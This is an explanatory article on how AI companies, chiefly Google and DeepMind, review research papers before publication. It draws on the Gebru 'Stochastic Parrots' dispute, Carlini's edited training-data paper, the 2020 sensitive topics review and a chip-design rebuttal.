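# How AI companies review research papers before publication

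## What is pre-publication review, and why do companies publish research?

Pre-publication review is an employer's or sponsor's check of a manuscript before its authors may release it. A sponsor is a company that funds outside research or supplies data or access for it. A researcher at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta who finishes a paper, for example on extracting private data from a chatbot, cannot post it online right away. Colleagues in other roles first check it for trade secrets, unpatented inventions, legal risks, potential bad publicity and information that could help competitors. The review ends when the researcher receives clearance, which is permission to publish.

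Publication review can matter enough to a researcher to contribute to a resignation. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years of work on machine learning security, during which getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult". Outsiders would not have noticed, since Carlini's papers kept appearing. They did so only because Carlini was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". Carlini wanted security research to be open by default and papers to be free of both publicity language and lawyers' hedging; by this account, DeepMind's leadership disagreed on both points. The essay gives one side of the dispute, and Carlini shared only with colleagues which papers ran into trouble and who objected.

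### Peer review and model release

Journals and conferences run their own check, peer review, in which independent experts judge a submission. According to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, most of these reviewers are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, and almost none are paid. The AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting and needed a committee of 28,000 people to handle them.

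Peer reviewers judge whether a result is new and sound. Company reviewers may do that too, but they work for the organisation that the paper could harm, and they can block a paper even if it is entirely correct. An author rejected by one conference can submit to another or post the manuscript without peer review, but has neither option if their employer refuses clearance.

Clearing a document for publication is also a separate decision from releasing a model, so the public can be using a model before its maker has published how it was tested. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. A spokesperson had said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it when the article appeared. Earlier that year, OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool and published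 the tool's safety document weeks later.

### Where the employer's power comes from

The company controls publication because it owns the work and has a legal right to keep it confidential. Under American copyright law, what employees write as part of their jobs generally belongs to the employer as "work for hire". Employment contracts go further. In a law journal article on invention assignment, Graves notes that countless employees sign contracts giving the employer their trade secrets, patentable inventions and copyrightable works. These terms are largely uncontroversial for a paper written at work with the company's computers and data. They cause conflict mainly over things an employee makes outside the workplace for a new venture.

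Such contracts define intellectual property broadly, even when the employer means to be generous. GitHub's *Balanced Employee IP Agreement* includes concepts, ideas and discoveries along with inventions and works of authorship, so a research finding fits the definition before the paper is written. The agreement covers only ownership and licensing, while the employee's contract and other company policies cover confidentiality.

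Google's confidentiality terms are public because employees sued over them. The judge set out the agreement's wording in *Doe v. Google*, a Superior Court of California order that followed a hearing in December 2021. The agreement defined confidential information as anything relating to Google or its business that was "not generally known", including research, development and technical data. Employees could not disclose it to any third party without prior written authorisation, during or after their employment. Google owned any confidential information they produced in their work. A new research result is by definition not generally known, so under these terms every unpublished paper is confidential until it is cleared.

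The judge found that this clause effectively banned employees from working for competitors, which California law forbids. That finding protects people who want to change jobs, but the judge did not decide whether a current employee may post a manuscript over the company's objection, and the ruling gives little reason to think one may. California law bars employers from forbidding staff to discuss their working conditions, but the same statute does not protect disclosures of trade secrets or other proprietary information. A researcher may therefore have more legal room to complain about the review than to publish a paper before it clears review.

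### Where the research appears

Companies can publish cleared research in several forms. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review. A conference paper has passed peer review, and in AI the large annual conferences carry more prestige than most journals. Companies also publish blog posts, which may announce a result in a few paragraphs or report it in full. A technical report is a company's own document describing a model, with no outside peer review. A system card focuses on a released system's risks and the safety tests its maker ran. A model card covers similar topics, usually more briefly.

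How a company publishes its research affects who checks the work. Outside reviewers can demand another experiment before they accept a conference paper. For a blog post or a technical report, the company's own reviewers may be the only people who can ask for changes before release.

Companies appear to have relied more on their own channels to publish research since 2020. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their co-authors examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own outlets, and note that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral already publish mostly that way. This evidence is indirect, because they counted funding statements in acknowledgements. A company's employees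 have little reason to thank their employer for a grant, so the true industry share is probably higher in every year.

### Reasons to publish, reasons to withhold

Companies commonly publish research. *Do firms publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018) found that 84% of the firms it sampled had contributed to at least one publication between 2011 and 2015. Economists have long found this odd, because a firm that publishes research it paid for gives the results to its rivals. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and identified five motives: getting access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting a patent strategy, building a reputation, and helping to sell products. Most of the studies that looked at firms covered a single industry, typically one such as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals. The five motives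 are a sensible guide to what an AI company might gain from publishing, but the review can't show which of them matter most to an AI company.

The best numbers concern access to outside science. Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, studied publications by listed American companies from 1990 to 2012. A company's own patents cited only 7% of its papers directly. Another 33% fed into its patents by a longer route: outside scientists built on the paper, and the company's later patents cited their work. IBM's 1986 discovery of high-temperature superconductivity is the showpiece. Sixteen IBM patents cited the original paper, and Shvadron puts their value at $146 million. A further 563 cited research by outsiders that descended from it, and the value associated with those patents comes to $1.9 billion. (That is what the patents were worth, and IBM might have earned some of it had it kept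 quiet.)

Good papers attract both outside attention and more company money, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that attention causes investment. To separate them, Shvadron used the fact that journals group papers into issues more or less at random. A paper that shares an issue with famous authors gets extra readers and citations for reasons unrelated to its merit. This extra attention led companies to invest more in science, patent more successfully and keep more of their researchers. The method depends on people leafing through printed journals, which AI researchers don't do, and the data stop in 2012, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

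Publishing also leads other researchers to do work closer to the company's. Shvadron found that when academics cited a corporate paper, their article resembled that paper more closely than their earlier work did. An AI company benefits when outsiders adopt its methods, software and tests, because these can become the field's standards and students arrive already trained in them.

Hiring is the motive that researchers feel most directly, because papers build their reputation outside the company. Shvadron cites a former Google Brain employee who said that Google for a time tied promotion to outside recognition of a researcher's work. But that reputation also makes researchers visible to competitors. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced his move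 in June 2026, a day after Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Shvadron's result on staff retention is evidence against the fear that publishing mainly helps people leave, but it is an average across many industries and is weak evidence about a few star researchers.

The main reason to withhold research is that rivals can copy it. Google researchers published the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Shvadron's findings help explain why publishing can help a company at some times and hurt it at others. Companies gained most from outside research in areas where they held patents and had strong research of their own, because they were well placed to use it. When few rivals could match Google's computers and staff, Google could expect to profit from improvements that others made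 to its ideas. Once OpenAI had a popular product, publishing looked less likely to benefit Google.

Some results are dangerous to publish, which gives companies a reason to withhold them that is unrelated to profit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes work on the internal mechanisms of models as relatively unproblematic to release, but some research on defending models against attack as safer unpublished, because attackers could learn from it how to defeat the defences. Refusals to publish are therefore hard to judge, since a company can cite safety when its real concern is competition, and an outsider who has not seen the paper can rarely tell the difference.

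### What scientists give up in order to publish

If researchers value publishing, a company that allows it should be able to pay them less. Stern tested this on biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999; final version in *Management Science*, 2004). Scientists who value open science will accept lower pay to take part in it, which Stern calls the preference effect. But a firm that takes part may also learn of discoveries sooner and become more productive, and it may share those gains with its staff through higher pay. Data are needed to tell which effect is larger.

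Comparing the pay of different scientists gives a misleading answer, because the ablest people tend to get both high salaries and the freedom to publish. Stern's solution was to compare job offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed 107 biologists, mostly postdoctoral researchers looking for permanent work, who had 223 offers among them. He dropped the jobs that involved no research and the people with only one offer. That left 66 scientists with 166 offers, and 123 of those had usable salary data. In simplified form, the model was:

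ln(salary of offer *j* to scientist *i*) = *a*ᵢ + *b* × (1 if the job allows publishing, 0 if not) + error

The term *a*ᵢ is a separate constant for each scientist. It accounts for ability and everything else that stays the same across one person's offers, so *b* measures only the difference between jobs that the same person could have taken. Permission to publish had almost no relation to pay when Stern left out these constants (the coefficient was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero), but *b* was −0.27 when he included them. Stern interprets this as a 27% discount and gives 25% as the average in his summary, though the exact conversion from logarithms is a salary about 24% lower.

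The estimate is less solid than its fame suggests. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the result depends on perhaps a dozen jobs that did not. When Stern excluded university jobs, to get closer to a choice between two companies, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. A related result held up better. Even among non-academic jobs, the strongest incentives to publish were associated with about 20% lower pay than the weakest. Stern urged caution about the sample size and acknowledged that biologists with doctorates might be an extreme case.

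An average of this kind conceals wide variation among scientists. In a later survey, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would require for industrial jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Some cared a great deal about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. A secretive company could therefore hire people who don't mind secrecy and pay them little extra for it, though the abler scientists tended to care more about publishing.

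The direction of Stern's finding is plausible for AI researchers today, but his percentage comes from biologists and should not be applied to them. The offers in his sample averaged a little over $60,000, and he recorded whether a job came with stock options but not what they were worth. When shares make up much of a researcher's pay, a gap in base salary is a poor measure of the difference between offers. An employee who owns shares also has a personal stake in keeping valuable results from rivals. Permission to publish can now depend on the subject and the researcher. Carlini's understanding before joining Anthropic was that the company published safety research but kept its work on training models and designing products private. Carlini also admitted to having received assurances that others might not get.

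Stern's reasoning implies that when a laboratory makes it harder to get papers cleared, the effect is much like a pay cut for researchers who accepted lower salaries in return for freedom to publish. Some will ask for more money, and others, like Carlini, will leave.

### Timeline

- 2010s: AI companies publish more and more at the leading conferences. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) contrasts this with firms in general, which were cutting back on public research, and treats the AI companies' openness as strategic.
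- 2020: Google introduces its sensitive topics review, an extra check by legal, policy and public relations staff for papers on listed subjects.
- 2023: Following the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, Google becomes more guarded about research that could help competitors.
- March 2025: Carlini leaves Google DeepMind over its approval process.
- April 2025: Seven current and former DeepMind scientists describe stricter vetting to the *Financial Times*, as The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relates. The new rules include a six-month embargo on strategic papers, and one researcher, whom Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes, cannot imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.
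- July 2026: The *Financial Times* reports that Google is overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and has reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

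## What steps does a paper pass through, and who can stop it?

Google's review is the best documented, largely because of a dispute over one paper. In November 2020 an executive ordered Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to retract a survey of the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She was out of the company within two weeks, and both sides' emails about the review became public. Google itself has disclosed less. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, it said it had updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency", but did not describe the steps. Google also has a public guide for employees who want to release code, *Getting Approval*, which is detailed enough to specify the buttons to click and shows how the company divides up a similar decision.

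### Registration and the manager's sign-off

Authors start by entering the draft in an internal system, which at Google was PubApprove. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email that the review applies to all papers submitted outside the company (reprinted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*). What the authors enter can decide who reads the paper, though registering it doesn't put it at risk. In early 2021 Google was trying out a questionnaire to rate projects for risk. A research executive expected most papers to need no extra vetting (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*).

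The author's manager and an expert in the subject then ask whether the work is sound and whether the company should publish it. According to a protest letter by Google employees, quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), nearly 30 colleagues assessed Gebru's paper before it entered PubApprove, and an expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, approved it. The colleagues could only advise. A manager can probably block a paper, as managers can with code. Google leaves the decision on code to the author's manager because its central open-source office often lacks the context, and a manager who is unsure can pass the decision up to a director or vice president. In general, the guide advises managers to approve unless there is a good reason not to.

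A manager's support does not guarantee clearance. Bengio's approval did not protect Gebru's paper. Carlini's disagreement was with DeepMind's leadership, and he praised the managers who handled the day-to-day work.

### Disclosure, privacy and legal checks

In the disclosure check, a reviewer looks for anything in the draft that would give away something the company wants to keep. Eight current and former employees described Google's standard review this way to Reuters (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, 2020). If the reviewer finds a trade secret, they can ask the authors to cut it. If they find an unpatented invention, they may ask the authors to wait until the company has filed for a patent.

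When Google releases code, some reviewers must approve the release, while others, marked "FYI", are only notified. Patent reviewers are marked "FYI" by default, so a release can apparently go ahead without their approval unless someone raises a specific concern. Google does not appear to have published the equivalent settings for papers, which would show who can veto a paper.

Privacy reviewers ask whether the paper exposes personal data, and lawyers ask whether it could help someone sue the company. Lawyers may formally be advisers, but few managers will approve a paper over their objection. In 2020 Carlini and others showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Their draft explained how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. They removed the discussion of legal risks after a review that ran to more than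 100 emails, according to Reuters.

Lawyers can get involved in reviewing a paper even when its subject is pleasant. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Margaret Mitchell, who later led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, wrote her first Google paper about software that detects smiles, partly because people think well of smiles. She still had to sit through rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss gender and race.

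### Policy, communications and competitive review

Policy and communications staff ask how regulators, journalists and the public will react. As part of its sensitive topics review, Google asks researchers to consult these teams before starting work on a listed subject. "Consult" suggests an advisory role, but it is hard to tell from Gebru's case how much weight their advice carries. In her email to colleagues, which Platformer also printed, she wrote that she had told them about the paper before writing it and had heard nothing back in two months except requests for updates.

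Another group at Google checks projects against the company's AI Principles, a list of ethical commitments from 2018. According to an undated one-page outline, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, the group's reviewers look at new research papers as well as product ideas. They weigh benefits against harms, apply precedents from earlier cases and decide whether to pursue the application. A council of senior executives decides cases that might affect several products. The outline focuses on applications and doesn't make clear whether the reviewers can block a paper. The council, however, can rule on a whole line of research. In 2021 it allowed work on large language models to continue "cautiously" but barred the launch of any such model without a full review.

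In the competitive review, the company checks whether the paper would help rivals or make its own products look bad. The people best placed to judge this often run those products and have the most to lose. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the company's oldest and most powerful divisions. At DeepMind in 2025, researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the *Financial Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Three former researchers said the group was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with others.

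### Final approval

Final approval at Google could be reversed. Gebru's paper entered review on October 7 and was approved the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. (The employees' letter dates the first approval to September, which is hard to reconcile with Simonite's account that Gebru first contacted her co-author Emily Bender that month.) The authors submitted the paper to a conference, but in late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru that product leaders and others had found it unacceptable.

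In his email, Dean blames the authors. He says they gave one day's notice instead of the two weeks Google required, and submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers' comments. A team from several departments then reviewed it, and he and Kacholia made the decision. In their letter, the employees maintain that the authors followed normal practice. Both sides agree that the paper was approved and that executives overrode the approval, so a Google author whose paper has cleared every ordinary step can still lose permission after submitting it.

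### What can happen to a paper

Papers are usually approved. By Dean's count, Google's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI alone in the year to December 2020. He told staff that the company had approved dozens by Gebru and her Google co-authors. He also acknowledged that reviewers often require changes.

Some edits are to the wording. In an internal email that Dastin and Dave saw, Carlini complained that Google's lawyers had required changes to the paper on training data, from "concerns" to "considerations" and from "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it had edited the paper thoroughly because it had found legal terms used inaccurately. That explanation is plausible for "breach", which the lawyers also struck out, but "concerns" is not a legal term.

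Reviewers can also require authors to remove a result. According to Carlini, the lawyers made the authors delete their finding that the model leaked copyrighted content, along with references to Google's technology. Reuters reported another case, in which a draft on recommendation systems warned that they could promote disinformation and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and the published version instead described how such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.

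An argument about a single paper can delay publication, and so can a general rule, such as DeepMind's six-month embargo. Simonite writes that Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning waited for months while managers debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by software at all.

A company's refusal binds its employees but not their outside co-authors. Google could tell its own staff to withdraw the paper on language models or remove their names, but it could not make Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, withdraw it. The paper was published with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors and no Google affiliation for her. Mitchell said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her name removed. The published paper on recommendation systems also left out credit to Google researchers, and Reuters could not establish why.

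### What makes a review strict

Two companies can ask the same questions and still treat authors very differently, depending largely on what happens when a reviewer doesn't reply. A reviewer can stop a paper by ignoring it if the company treats silence as refusal, but not if it treats silence as consent. Google instructs authors in its code guide to wait while a review is pending, but makes an exception for staff who publish sample code for existing products. These staff can approve their own release on the manager's behalf, and they have someone to contact if the launch isn't complete within three business days.

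A deadline for reviewers has a similar effect. Google's two-week rule, as Dean described it, sets how much notice authors must give, but his email doesn't commit reviewers to finishing on time.

A paper's chance of clearance also depends on how many people must approve it. If five reviewers each object to one paper in twenty, independently of one another, about 23% of papers will meet at least one objection (1 − 0.95⁵). Real reviewers tend to worry about the same papers, which lowers that figure, but adding a person with a veto never makes clearance easier.

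Review is also stricter when reviewers ask a broader question. An author can usually settle an objection about a trade secret by deleting the secret, but almost any paper can be accused of overlooking relevant work. Dean gave this as the reason for rejecting Gebru's paper and wrote that Google aimed "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in its rigour. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, found this odd. He said his own papers had always been checked for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). Gebru's paper had 128 references, and Bender was willing to add more. The conference's reviewers later accepted it.

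When authors get written reasons, they know what to fix. Kacholia sent Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws but told him to read it to Gebru and not to send it. Gebru said it contained no specific edits and criticized the paper as too bleak. According to Simonite, Google said managers didn't want the document sent because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company. Gebru wrote a six-page reply without knowing whose objections she was answering.

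Gebru also had no one to appeal to. Kacholia had delivered the order and received her reply, and Dean had shared in the decision. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors can usually work through managers' objections, but this depends on goodwill, and Gebru had little of it by then. A formal appeal would send the dispute to someone who had not already ruled on it.

Reviewers who run the product under study have an obvious conflict of interest. Microsoft handled this differently when Gebru worked there. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published evidence that commercial software for identifying gender from photographs, including Microsoft's, did far worse on Black women than on white men. Gebru had given her bosses little warning, but the only consequence was that a product manager questioned her about the study, and the lab even promoted press coverage of it. Simonite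 attributes this to Microsoft keeping its research division fairly isolated from the business. By contrast, after Gebru left Google, a source there told him that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

### An invented example

Researchers at a fictional company finish a paper five weeks before a conference deadline. They have measured how often the company's chatbot reveals personal data and compared the rate with that of a rival's chatbot. Under a light review process, policy staff have five working days to object, and the product team has no vote. Under a strict one, every reviewer must approve the paper, with no deadline for doing so, and the lawyers must review the draft again after any change.

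| Time left | Light process | Strict process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | The authors register the draft. Their manager and an expert begin reading. | The authors register the draft. A questionnaire flags it because it tests a company product. |
| 4 weeks | Both approve. The disclosure reviewer asks the authors to remove the name of an internal dataset. | The manager approves. The disclosure reviewer and the lawyers begin reading. |
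| 3 weeks | The authors remove it. Policy staff receive the draft. | The lawyers want a passage on privacy law rewritten. Policy staff have not replied. |
| 2 weeks | Nobody has objected, so the authors have clearance. | Policy staff approve. The head of the chatbot product objects by phone to the comparison with the rival. |
| 1 week | The authors tidy the figures. | The authors cut the comparison and return the draft to the lawyers. |
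| Deadline | The authors submit the full paper. | The lawyers are still reading, and the authors miss the deadline. |

Although nobody at the strict company refused the paper, the authors have lost a result and must wait for another conference, and they can't post a preprint in the meantime. Next time they may leave such a comparison out of the draft they send to reviewers.

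## What changed in Google's review in 2020?

Google's ordinary review mainly checked what a finished paper might disclose. In 2020 the company added the sensitive topics review, which applies only to certain subjects and begins before the research does. Reuters revealed it on December 23, three weeks after Gebru left, using internal webpages and interviews with staff. The reporters could not date the page they quoted, but three current employees said the policy had begun in June.

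### Which subjects counted as sensitive

The list had dozens of subjects. Some were methods, such as analysing faces or emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others were countries (China, Iran and Israel), industries (oil, insurance, telecoms and home security) or contentious topics such as religion and COVID-19. Google also listed location data, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems, and studies of bias in its own services. Its parent company, Alphabet, had businesses in several of these areas, including YouTube and the self-driving car company Waymo, so the list covered research that could hurt Alphabet commercially as well as research that might offend people.

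Researchers who had consulted the legal, policy and public relations teams about a listed subject still had to go through the ordinary review afterwards. According to one internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Early advice can save researchers from working for months on a paper that the company will refuse. It also lets staff talk them out of a study before they write it up, in which case outsiders would never hear of the study.

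The policy was especially awkward for the Ethical AI team, whose job included studying bias in Google's products. Mitchell and three other staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. Mitchell said that if the company blocked appropriate research for reasons that peer reviewers would not accept, it had "a serious problem of censorship".

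### Three papers that Google toned down

Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to show its technology in a negative light.

| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Mentioned YouTube. Listed "concerns" about disinformation, unfair results, too little variety and political polarisation. | Mentions no Google products. Credits such systems with the ability to promote accurate information, fairness and variety. |
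| Software for understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes made by Google Translate. | States that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations. |
| Language models that memorise training data | Reported that a model leaked copyrighted text, and discussed copyright and privacy law. | Omits the legal risks. |

Shortly before the first paper was published, the senior manager asked its authors for a positive tone, but added that this did not mean hiding "the real challenges". A researcher later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products. Removing YouTube's name might be defensible in a paper about recommendation systems in general, but replacing a list of harms with a list of benefits is harder to defend because it changes what readers learn about the technology.

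The change to the translation paper was the mildest, and Reuters based its report of it on a single source. A careful reader can still work out that Google Translate made mistakes, but only by combining two sentences.

The third paper was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which Carlini co-wrote. The copyrighted text that he and his co-authors recovered included a page from a Harry Potter novel. On February 8, 2021, about two months after the paper came out, Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues roughly 1,200 words about the lawyers' "deeply insidious" edits. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) quotes the email. The lawyers had softened "dangers" to "risks" and deleted the word "sensitive". Carlini objected that academics had described a result as worrying and a lawyer had made them change it "to sound nicer", which he called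 "Big Brother stepping in".

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said it had no issue with the topics. Fear of lawsuits may explain the edits better than either account. A copyright owner suing Google could have quoted a Google paper reporting that language models leak copyrighted text, so the lawyers had a reason to remove that finding and the references to Google's technology. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for the edit to the word "dangers", which isn't an admission of anything specific.

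Reuters did not show that the sensitive topics review was responsible for all three changes. Recommendation systems were on the list of sensitive topics, but lawyers had been asking for changes to Google papers for years. It is also unclear how common such edits were. Three is a small number compared with the more than 1,000 research projects Dean counted in the previous year, but reporters could find only the cases that someone was willing to leak.

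### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" was the paper that led to Gebru's departure. Its title compares language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them. The paper contained no new experiments. According to Information Age (2020), it covered four risks of large models: the energy and money they consume, the racism and sexism they pick up from the web, the research effort they draw away from systems that might understand language, and their use in spreading misinformation. It mentioned BERT, the Google model that by then was helping to run the company's search engine, and OpenAI's GPT-3 more than a dozen times each.

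Simonite traces the paper to September 2020, when Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models without inviting anyone from their team. Gebru also wrote to Bender that month, and the two decided to write a paper together. Google approved the paper internally on October 8.

Several senior people at Google knew well in advance that the paper was coming, though they may not have read it. Gebru told Dean about the draft that October, in reply to her annual review, and he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She had also told the communications department, and Marian Croak, an executive on one of Google's internal review councils, asked her for a copy.

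About a week before Thanksgiving, a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar with two and a half hours' notice. At the meeting, Kacholia gave her until November 27 to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. On Thanksgiving Day, November 26, Gebru's manager read her the unsigned list of objections. One was that Google had "engineered" all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. This was a defence of Google's products, and even if it was true, the paper could still be right about language models in general. Gebru sent her reply the next day, and on November 30 Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would comply.

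Gebru sent two emails on December 1. The first, to Kacholia, offered to remove her own name from the paper if Google would tell her who had reviewed it and how, and would set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was stable. The second, which Platformer later printed, went to an internal list for women and their allies and told them to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. Kacholia rejected the offer on December 2 and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the second email. Google says Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired.

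Dean gave the company's version to staff the following day. He objected to the late submission and said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later research showing much greater efficiency. He also said it brought up bias without covering recent work on reducing it. At a staff meeting in February, he said the paper used data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source.

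Gebru and her supporters described it as censorship, made worse by how Google treated her as a Black woman. In an open letter, colleagues complained that Google had not given the authors a chance to revise the paper. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

Dean may well have been right about the energy figures, and an error of that size would deserve correction. But it would have affected only one of the paper's eight sections, and the conference was not until March, so Google could have made approval conditional on correcting that section and adding newer references. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. Some employees blamed the paper's closeness to the search business, while others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI saw Gebru's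 group as intruding on their territory. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review, so it is unclear whether the new policy played any part.

### Did the two-week rule matter?

Dean's complaint about lateness is the easiest part of his account to test, because Google's staff had records of when reviews took place. According to Vice, they wrote in their letter that most approvals came right before the submission deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Google regularly approved papers that had missed the two-week notice period.

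The figures come from people who were campaigning for Gebru, and Vice does not give the number of papers or the period they covered. The figures also don't show that Google invented the rule. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for "this sort of review", which could mean that some papers needed more notice than others. But if Google usually tolerated late papers, lateness alone is a poor explanation for punishing this one.

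The dates further weaken lateness as an explanation. The authors entered the paper for review on October 7, and Kacholia gave her order about six weeks later, three times the required notice. Lateness might explain why reviewers had not finished before the authors submitted the paper, but not why the company demanded a withdrawal in November instead of asking for changes.

Dean also complained about missing references, but Le Roux said reviewers had never judged the literature reviews in his papers. The employees who described the standard review to Reuters also spoke of trade secrets, not missing references. Le Roux was speaking only about his own papers, and reviewers may have read papers on contentious subjects more critically. He also said that strict rules make it easy to discriminate if managers can choose when to enforce them, which applies to both of Dean's complaints. Google's rules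 gave it grounds to object to the paper, but the evidence suggests that it did not apply those rules to everyone.

### What Google changed in 2021

On February 19, 2021, Google fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by moving confidential files outside the company. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's firing. The same day, Google's research executives held the staff meeting at which Dean criticised the data in Gebru's paper. He also admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", according to BusinessLIVE, which based its report on a recording. He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director who had joined from Uber the previous September, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of research that criticised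 the company.

The main practical change was the risk questionnaire, which Google planned to introduce everywhere by the end of June. Google also put Croak in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias and technology for disabled people, and hired consultants to assess racial equity in its AI organisation. Dean separately apologised that Google had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity", and announced that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews.

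He also promised researchers firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". In practice, this meant lawyers and product teams were more involved in sensitive or commercial work. Together, the changes made review more predictable for most papers and probably stricter for the few that could embarrass the company. They did not obviously address anonymous objections or the lack of an independent appeal.

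Google also lost some goodwill outside the company because of the dispute. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, Simonite reports, and Luke Stark, an academic in Ontario who studies AI's effects on society, refused a $60,000 grant from the company. Mitchell had warned executives about this kind of damage, arguing that publishing the paper would support the case that Google could police itself. Nine Democrats in Congress later wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to question its commitment to preventing AI's harms.

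### The chip-design rebuttal

A second dispute, which ended in 2022, was about a paper that Google had been proud to publish. Chip designers have to decide where to place a chip's large components, a task called floorplanning. Shorter wires between components generally make a better chip. Google researchers, including Dean, reported in an April 2020 preprint and then in *Nature* in June 2021 that an AI system could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

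Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, had the job of assessing whether the company could sell the system. He describes what followed in a lawsuit filing, the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), so most of the inside account is one party's allegation. By his account, the tests gave mixed results. Versions of Google's system beat two commercial tools on 13 of 20 designs, but those wins were spread across eight versions, and a third of one competitor's runs had failed for reasons no one identified. His team also compared the system with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. The two did about equally well on most designs, but simulated annealing did better on crowded ones.

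Chatterjee feared that exaggerated claims would mislead shareholders and a company negotiating a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million. In April 2021 Google gave him a written warning for unprofessionally making "uncredible claims" of fraud and misconduct. After the *Nature* paper appeared, he and several colleagues began writing a rebuttal with outside scientists, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Design". They found that RePlAce, an academic program, produced layouts with 26% better wire length than Google's system while using 100,000 times less computation. Simulated annealing with six hours of computing also outperformed Google's system, even when that system had 48 hours of training on the same designs and another six to refine the result.

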